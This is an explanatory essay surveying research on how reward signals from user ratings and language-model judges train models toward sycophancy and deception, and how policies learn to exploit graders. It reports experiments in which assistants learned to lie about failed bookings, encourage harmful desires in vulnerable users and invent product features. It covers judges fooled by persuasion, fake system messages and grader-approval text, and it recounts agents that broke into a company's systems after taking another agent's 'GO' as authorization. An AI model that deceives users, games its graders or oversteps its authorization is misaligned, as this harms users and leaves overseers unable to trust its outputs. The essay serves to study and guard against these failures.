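In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

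OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

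Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one. If the developer adds a signal that scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher, or one that scores it 0.3 points higher, the frank answer still wins. But if the developer adds one 0.5-point signal and two 0.3-point signals, the flattering answer wins by 0.1 points.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't present an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. User approval therefore probably contributed, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

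Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users given the model seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the test relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass it.

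The company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking with each new model, came closer to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give interactive testing more weight.

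Both evaluations relied on people, but the testers had an advantage over the users in the A/B test because they knew how the model was supposed to behave and their job was to examine it. Even so, their criticism was too vague to outweigh the users' clicks.

### What training on approval can teach

Meta tested the effect of user approval more directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply. Users do this for about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly.

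The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. The training reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three, but weighted predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

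The models' tone also became more cheerful. When the training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model repeatedly ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Because the versions differed only in one weight, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the GPT-4o incident, but these unnecessarily affectionate goodbyes are not examples of convincing errors.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced something closer to one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, though only with simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model whose behavior was almost entirely acceptable. In each round of training, it talked with users played by another language model, which gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones.

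In one of the four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A user who is told that her flight is booked can ask questions, but she can't check the answers until she tries to travel.

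In another setting, the assistant had therapy-like conversations with simulated users. The researchers made some of these users easy to influence, so that they approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful desire, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings and standard tests can easily miss such selective behaviour, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

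Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding examples of safe behaviour helped little, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. The filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to recognize as deception.

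Training also changed the model's justifications. When the researchers let a trained model write out private reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The training had not included such reasoning, so it had never directly rewarded these excuses. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

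The researchers chose four situations in which a user's approval conflicts with her welfare, and they admit that one was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users would do so.

### Why annotators and users create different incentives

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that feedback from annotators differs importantly from feedback from users. According to Williams and colleagues, one difference is that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals her opinions, worries and plans in the conversation, and the model can adapt its reply to them. This difference mostly disappears when annotators hold the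 conversations themselves.

Annotators also tend to follow written guidelines, and they usually judge answers to other people's questions. Someone who wrote a business plan may well enjoy an answer that praises it, but an annotator gets no particular pleasure from that praise.

Users know things that annotators don't, so Williams and colleagues go too far when they conclude that annotators must be strictly harder to game than users. As Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted from it. On 100 comparisons from Miroyan and colleagues' website, three experts agreed with the original voters only 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement must reflect taste, but a user can also notice when sensible-sounding advice doesn't fit her circumstances, which an annotator doesn't know.

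In the booking example, the annotator could have the advantage, because she would recognize the lie at once if the developer showed her the tool's error message. Which of the two is easier to fool depends on who can see the relevant facts, and developers can change that without letting anyone argue with the model.

### Rating before and after the consequences

A user who rates an answer immediately can judge whether it is clear, pleasant and consistent with what she already knows. If she asked for advice, she usually can't yet know whether it will work. Real ratings suggest that this matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left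 moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having actually adopted the chatbot's moral judgement or acted on its advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. But approval remained above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

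These comparisons are less clear-cut than they look. Expressions of regret were often among the signs of harm, so the worse ratings from users who expressed regret are unsurprising. Only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. Still, the users who adopted false beliefs illustrate a problem for any system that relies on ratings, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

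One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing an answer:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. Suppose a television is worth 0.9 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant raises her confidence that it has 8K from 30% to 95%, the foresight value rises from −0.43 to about 0.81. If the television doesn't have 8K, it will still be worth −1 to her after she buys it, whatever she believed beforehand.

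Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customers. It gave its ratings either right after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' choices fell. The assistant learned, among other things, to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

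The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature. They could ask about the feature and the price, and then decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and again afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
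| Participants' rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, the participants rated the misleading assistant about as highly as the honest one. They could ask it about the feature that mattered, but they had only its answer to rely on. The delay improved their ratings by letting them learn the facts and experience some of the consequences of being wrong.

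A television's resolution is easy to reveal afterwards, but the consequences of medical or financial advice may take years to appear, and then it may be unclear whether the advice caused them. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating outcomes, and argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort predictions that don't depend on what it tells the user. But a simulator can be wrong, and training would then reward advice that works only in the simulation. Real long-term behaviour could be used instead, but Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether users keep returning to a chatbot can be much harder to predict than heart reactions.

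### Weaknesses that graders inherit

The evidence from raters and users supports premise 2, that the graders used in training lack a vigilant listener's abilities. But part of that weakness comes from the human ratings that reward models learn to imitate, which people give without replying to the answers.

Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. The model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals of harmful requests, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, and a more accurate model would have reproduced this bias more closely.

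Automated graders do not necessarily inherit every weakness of human raters in full. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that raw user approval would suggest, but it did not reliably reject them either.

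Other weaknesses don't come from humans, such as a language-model judge's acceptance of an answer that is just a single bracket. Replacing the judge with human raters who don't reply would stop a policy from earning rewards that way, but the policy could still earn them with flattery or an irrelevant citation.

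## Whether language-model judges check claims as people do

A judge that accepts a single bracket as a solution has failed to check something, but we can infer little from this about how it handles a justification that a person might also believe. Whether judges check such justifications depends partly on what vigilance could mean for a language model.

Nobody knows whether language models have anything like the mental mechanisms behind human vigilance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model can produce what looks just like a human judgement without judging. It lists seven differences between humans and models, including motivation and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). Even if this is right, training rewards whatever the judge accepts, however it reaches its verdict, so looking at the verdicts is enough here.

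On this view, a judge checks content if it is less likely to accept claims that conflict with its evidence or with what it can work out. It checks sources if it gives less weight to speakers who are likely to be wrong or have a reason to mislead. A judge may fail at either because it can't find the flaw or because it doesn't use an ability it has. A more capable model might overcome the first problem and still have the second.

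### Appeals that have nothing to do with the mathematics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive phrasing could raise the marks of wrong mathematics solutions. They took questions from six benchmarks, from simple arithmetic to university level, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Human annotators checked that each solution still followed a traceable line of reasoning. Fourteen judge models then marked the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal. The appeals did not change the mathematics, so they should not have affected the marks.

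All 14 judges were susceptible to persuasive appeals. For four of them, the researchers counted how often each kind of appeal raised the average mark across six benchmarks, which gave 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Appeals to reciprocity, which present the writer's effort as deserving something in return, raised the mark in 23 combinations. Appeals to the judge's consistency with its own earlier verdicts raised it in 22, appeals to authority in 18, flattery in 16, claims that most people agreed in 11, and appeals to pity in seven. With one judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, pity lowered the mark on all six benchmarks.

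The changes were small. Consistency had the largest average effect, a rise of 3.55%, and even that average excludes cases where the mark did not rise. The 8% maximum that Hwang and colleagues report corresponds to one judge on one benchmark, where GPT-3.5-turbo's average mark rose from 3.88 to 4.19.

The marks that judges gave without any appeal are more worrying. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the wrong solutions average marks of 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some of this may be fair credit for correct steps, but the high marks suggest that these judges' main weakness was checking the mathematics.

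### Explanations that fit a wrong answer

A judge has good reason to consider an explanation because, unlike a plea for sympathy, it is relevant to whether an answer is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied 14 judges that can process images. Each judge received an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer. In some conditions, it also received an explanation supporting that answer. The judges had no reference answer and had to check the proposed one against the image.

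The judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average when the answers had no explanation, and 70.3% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification. Arguments that used persuasion techniques did no better, at 70.1%, so an explanation that made sense was enough to raise acceptance.

Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. They were evidently sensitive to whether the explanation supported the answer, which is a limited check of content. But they often missed explanations that supported the answer and contradicted the image.

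Explanations also made the judges accept more of the correct answers, 87.4% instead of 76.7%. To separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. It gives each judge two numbers:

discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

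criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes zero and smaller shares become negative. A judge with a lower criterion accepts more answers, both correct and wrong. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of correct ones when it saw no explanation. With a plain justification, it rejected 17.7% of wrong answers and 4.8% of correct ones. Its discriminability rose a little, from about 0.58 to 0.74, while its criterion dropped from about −0.53 to −1.30.

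Across all the judges, plain justifications lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average and had no clear effect on discriminability. (In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a small model's criterion also fell when a user kept insisting.) The judges' false positive rate rose by more than 12 percentage points, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice, because it fell by less than two points. The judges' gains on correct answers made up for most of their losses on wrong ones.

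The judges answered only about half of these questions correctly on their own, so a lack of ability may explain many of their mistakes. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions and paired them with wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly when asked directly, yet they accepted 16% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 23% when a persuasive one was. In at least some of these failures, then, the judge could work out the right answer but didn't use it.

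One remedy was to make the judge answer the question before seeing the proposed answer. This puts it in roughly the position of the participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, who believed they had already given a different answer. Answering first raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13% compared with explanations alone. Instructing the judge to decide conservatively raised it by 25%, although this helped some judges a great deal and others not at all.

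Two of the most recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, so not every judge has this weakness. But explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

The false positive rates are higher than the rate at which Trouche and colleagues' participants accepted their own wrong arguments, which was about a third. But those participants were solving logic problems and had no images to check, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or language-model judges are more vigilant.

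### Finding a flaw and acting on it

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured ability and use separately, in more than a million trials with six models from four families. The models read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention at a company seeking investment, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. In the most important trials, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers varied whether this source made a bare claim, described a sound method, or described the method and added statistics, which were either valid or impossible.

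In the retention scenario, the source reported a rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of about 1.7 points either side, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow. The advertising scenario compared 14 regions, split into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to make that split, so the test the source described could not produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the source claimed 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the source reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to correlate so closely.

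To measure the models' ability to find the flaws, Pradhan and Goley gave them each claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six models found the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five found the impossible correlation in at least 75%, but GPT-5.4 found it in only 20%. No model found the impossible p-value in more than 23%. The finding that models can detect fabrications in isolation therefore holds well for the first scenario, less uniformly for the disease scenario, and hardly at all for the advertising scenario.

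To measure use, they asked for a single estimate based on the whole thread and calculated how far it moved towards the dissenting source:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

Reliance measures how far a model's answer moves from the others' estimate toward the dissenter's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If the others say 82%, the dissenter says 49% and the model answers 55%, its reliance is 27/33, or about 0.82. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance averaged 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Across models, the dissenter had more influence when giving valid statistics than when only describing the method, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase.

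Pradhan and Goley also used a language model to classify the written reasoning that preceded each estimate. The results for Opus 4.5 show how rarely it used its ability to find the flaw:

| Scenario | Identified the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Questioned the statistic when combining sources | Endorsed the source after questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 15% | 65% |
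| Return on advertising | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 2% | 89% |

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, recommended giving the analyst's figures significant weight anyway, and settled on an estimate close to the analyst's.

The combined task alone could not show whether a model that relied on an impossible interval didn't know how wide intervals should be or knew and failed to apply it. The review rules out the first explanation for the retention scenario, because the same models found the same flaw almost every time. A developer who ran only the review would wrongly conclude that the models could be trusted to weigh such evidence.

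However, the two tasks differed in what they asked for as well as in the number of sources. One asked for a review and the other for an estimate, so the models may have skipped the check because nobody requested it. Pradhan and Goley tested this by adding an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. Opus's reliance fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones, while Sonnet's fell by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively. Pradhan and Goley describe the general result as blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet well, but Opus was clearly more selective. Listing the exact checks to make reduced Opus's reliance on impossible statistics further, by 0.39, but also reduced its reliance on valid ones by 0.18.

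The researchers also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. When a model received the claim alone, a simple classifier trained on this activity could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones, even in a scenario it had not been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo. When the model received all four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

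This suggests that the models usually skipped the check rather than finding the flaw and disregarding it. Much less often, a model questioned the statistic and still endorsed the source, which is a different failure. Classifying the activity after the written reasoning also gave results near chance, although the method could have missed a faint or complicated signal.

People would not necessarily do better. Pradhan and Goley cite research in which meaningless equations made non-experts think more highly of a study. Few readers of an office message thread would know the lowest p-value possible with 14 regions.

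### Checking who is speaking

*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that language-model judges changed their verdicts when the label saying who had written an answer changed. They favoured answers attributed to an expert most, followed by those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author. The effect was larger for creative writing than for explanatory answers. Although it is often sensible to trust experts more, an unsupported label is weak evidence of expertise, and these judges could read the answers for themselves.

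A listener also needs to consider what the speaker wants. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that models weighed speakers' incentives very well in controlled tests but did worse with realistic material such as online advertisements.

Robinson and colleagues also describe a real failure from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had written in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorized harm. When another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, the first agent took this as authorization and ran the code.

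Their own experiments used six recent models as agents that had to make decisions to complete a task. In four tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites that also contained viruses. In ten, it had to choose the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam, and in another ten it had to choose a safe change to a computer program. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the correct choice and either recommended it or steered the agent away from it.

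The models solved about 70% of the tasks on average without advice and 91% with good advice. Compared with no advice, malicious advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 percentage points. Models that did better on their own were not significantly better at resisting bad advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the adviser's proposed action from −1 for harmful to 1 for ideal. The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but tend to follow it without evaluating it. The averages support this, although the models may have misjudged some of the bad advice they followed. The researchers suspect that RLHF made the models too trusting by rewarding them for satisfying users, but their experiments don't test that explanation.

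Warning the agents that advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the lost points, but it also lowered success by 15.6 points when the advice was good. Similarly, the instruction to check statistics made Sonnet distrust valid ones.

A more elaborate method recovered 36.4 points. It uses three separate queries to keep the adviser's words out of the evaluation. The first extracts the recommended action, the second, which omits the advice, rates where that action would lead, and the third chooses an action independently. The program then follows the adviser over the agent's own choice only if it estimates the adviser's usefulness to be higher than the agent's ability.

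This method lost 17.2 points when the advice was good because it sets a high threshold for following advice that conflicts with the agent's own choice. With the researchers' settings, if the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5 and the agent makes a single decision, a favourable rating *v* raises usefulness to 0.5 + 0.25*v*². An agent with an estimated ability of 0.7 will then follow advice against its own choice only if it rates the proposed action above about 0.89. If its estimated ability is 0.75 or higher, even a perfect rating is not enough.

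Someone who judges a proposal without hearing the reasons for it can't be misled by bad reasons, but she loses much of what listeners gain from communication because she can't learn from good reasons.

### Deciding between two advocates

A court has to be open to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models handle this. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so experts had disagreed about the answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, which used different models or the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

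Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each should win about half the time if the judge's decision doesn't depend on who argues. They measured persuadability as the distance from that result:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If an advocate wins 75% of trials, the judge scores 0.25. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

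A judge can have a low persuadability score without judging independently. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all the judges when its advocates had only the facts of the case to work from. Yet swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had chosen at random. When it received only an argument against its initial verdict, it reversed that verdict in 82% of trials. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning also had a fairly low score, but it changed its verdict in only 17% of trials in each test. GPT-5-nano's score was probably low because it could not distinguish the better advocate from the worse one.

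All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more separate points, but both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer, so the judges did not share a simple preference for longer arguments. Human participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations were more persuaded when they heard more factual claims, but they had no opposing advocate to compare with their persuader.

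Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, consistent with the model judges' verdicts. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. One graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro clearly below the others.

The models therefore seem to respond to some features of arguments that the graduates thought unimportant, or to ignore some that they valued. This does not show that the models judged worse, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90 agreements, and so did not provide a clear standard. The graduates also compared two arguments for the same side, whereas the models decided cases between opposing sides.

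### People and models on the same material

Few studies directly compare model judges with people. In the clearest result, reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that model judges penalized answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. If the uncertainty is justified, the models judge worse than people, because penalizing it gives speakers a reason to sound more confident than the evidence allows.

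People are also vulnerable to appeals unrelated to the evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations in which human and AI persuaders tried to steer people towards wrong answers. After adjustment for other features of the conversation, the odds of success were 1.83 times as high when the persuader used flattery and 1.58 times as high when they made misleading statements. These are associations, and flattery may have been more common in conversations where the persuader was already succeeding. The results also can't be compared with the 16 of 24 cases in which flattery raised a judge's marks, because this study counted people's choices, while the test of the judge measured small changes in a grade.

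*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) comes closer to giving people and models the same test. Nineteen undergraduates and three language models assessed a model's answers to 40 competition-level mathematics questions, sometimes with a justification and sometimes without. To find out which models could stand in for human raters, the researchers measured how often the models and the students agreed. Agreement does not show who was harder to fool, because a model and the students agree just as much when they all accept a bad justification as when they all reject it.

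## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed grader

When a judge wrongly accepts an answer during training, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write the same kind of answer again, so a rare error can become common. But the judge can't reward an error that the policy never makes, so a list of the judge's weaknesses isn't enough to predict what the policy will learn.

### How often a flaw earns a reward

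Lyu and colleagues base the prediction on a pattern's exposure, their term for the average number of rewards it earns per round (answers × share with the pattern × false positive rate).

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per round. In 2% of them, it skips the mathematics and just states that the answer is correct, and the judge accepts 60% of these. The judge then rewards about 3 errors per round (256 × 0.02 × 0.60), or about 300 in 100 rounds. A pattern that appears only once in 10,000 answers would be rewarded fewer than three times in 100 rounds, even if the judge always accepted it.

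The total of 300 is probably too low, because each reward makes the pattern more common in later rounds. Two of the runs nearly match the example. Before training, the policy claimed in just over 2% of its answers that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. From the exposure, about 3.3 rewards per round, Lyu and colleagues predicted that exploitation would begin at about round 80. It began at round 60 in one run and round 50 in the other. (They dated the start of exploitation from the point where accepted wrong answers of this kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.)

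### Why hard questions matter

The number of rewards is only half of the calculation, because GRPO gives some rewards more weight than others. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a problem. The group's mean reward is then *q*, so an accepted answer lies 1 − *q* above it. The standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), and dividing one by the other gives

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

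This is about 2.5 when one answer in eight passes and 0.5 when six do. On a hard problem, most of the policy's honest attempts fail, so a trick that passes is often the only answer that does and has a large effect on the update.

In the first ten rounds of the experiment, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

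The judge also rejects the trick some of the time, and each rejection makes the policy less likely to repeat it. A second formula from Lyu and colleagues balances the two effects, with *q* now standing for the share of the policy's ordinary answers that the judge accepts:

average advantage of a pattern = (false positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. If it accepts 21% of ordinary answers, as it might on hard problems, the pattern's average advantage is about 0.96, and the pattern spreads. If it accepts 64% of ordinary answers, the average advantage is about −0.08, and the pattern slowly disappears, even though the judge is equally wrong about the pattern in both cases. In one run, the judge accepted a fake system message on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary answers, and the fake message never spread.

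This supports the more careful version of premise 3, since an error that the judge often accepts can still disappear during training if the policy's other answers pass more often.

### Predicting the first exploit

To test whether exposure predicts what a policy will learn, Lyu and colleagues first measured how often seven judges accepted 14 worthless patterns, such as a lone bracket, a message telling the grader to approve, and a claim of correctness in French. They then needed a policy that would produce these patterns, but only 19 of their base model's 174,760 answers matched any of them. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded such answers fewer than 0.03 times per round.

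The researchers avoided this problem by planting the patterns. In a short fine-tuning stage, they replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the policy's training examples with examples of each pattern. They made three starting versions of the policy and rotated the amounts, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another. The judges' false positive rates stayed the same, so the researchers could separate the effect of how often the policy produced a pattern from the effect of how often the judges wrongly accepted it.

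The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, always on hard problems. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five, it ranked highest on neither measure.

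Those 12 runs began from only three versions of the policy, so they are not independent confirmations. Six further runs each began from their own version. In each, the researchers planted two patterns, chosen so that exposure and either the false positive rate or the production rate would predict different first exploits, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six runs.

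In two of these six runs, the policy switched from exploiting one flaw in the judge to exploiting another, which exposure can't predict. The policy initially wrote "{" in about 2.5% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. It wrote "Thought process:" in only about 0.6%, but the judge accepted that on 86%. The bracket took hold first, at round 40. As it filled more of each group of eight answers, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, so further brackets gained little. "Thought process:" was still well above that average, and by round 300 it had replaced the bracket in both runs. Over a long run, then, a policy can move from the flaw that is easiest to find to the one that works most reliably, provided it still sometimes writes answers that exploit the second flaw.

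A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety in training. The clearest comparison is between a small reasoning model and a verifier that other researchers had made by fine-tuning it:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Accepts "{" | 13% of problems | 63% of problems |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% of problems | 61% of problems |
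| Runs on hard problems with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The accuracy test uses answers that contain almost none of the 14 patterns, so a judge can score higher on it while becoming easier to exploit. But a judge can be both accurate and hard to exploit. Another judge, xVerify, had an accuracy of 0.985 and accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it in its six runs. Among more recent judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the bracket on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

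Blocking a known flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in an earlier run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 rounds later than before in one run and 20 rounds later in the other.

These results all come from one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 rounds on problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let in through carelessness. The six later runs used 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to the 1% of cheating examples that was enough for cheating to resurface in reinforcement learning in a study by Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues. The policy did not exploit the grader when the fine-tuning data contained no planted patterns.

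### From brackets to convincing errors

The patterns in this experiment are degenerate outputs that any reader would reject. The same arithmetic applies to convincing errors, but they start with far more exposure than a bracket does. Language models already write fluent explanations of wrong answers whenever they get a hard question wrong, so nobody has to plant them.

Wrong answers may not spread during training even when the judge accepts most of them. In Cai and colleagues' tests, judges that had no reference answer accepted about 70% of wrong answers and 87% of correct ones when each came with an ordinary justification. If a policy trained against such a judge answers 20% of questions correctly, the judge accepts about 73% of its answers overall. The judge accepts wrong answers with ordinary justifications slightly less often than average, so training discourages them.

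Now suppose that one kind of wrong answer, say one with an invented quotation, passes 85% of the time. That is well above the average, so training will make such answers more common. Correct answers pass even more often and may eventually replace the invented quotations on questions where the policy can answer correctly, but the invented quotations will persist on other questions. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy, so this example only illustrates the condition. A judge's overall false positive rate doesn't show how much a misleading device raises the chance of acceptance over an ordinary answer, which is the quantity that matters.

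### Over-optimizing a reward model

A yes-or-no judge's mistakes are easy to count. A reward model gives every output a score, and small errors in those scores can add up even when no single output looks like a trick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when training optimizes a policy too far against such scores. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

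Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model's preferences between pairs of outputs. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

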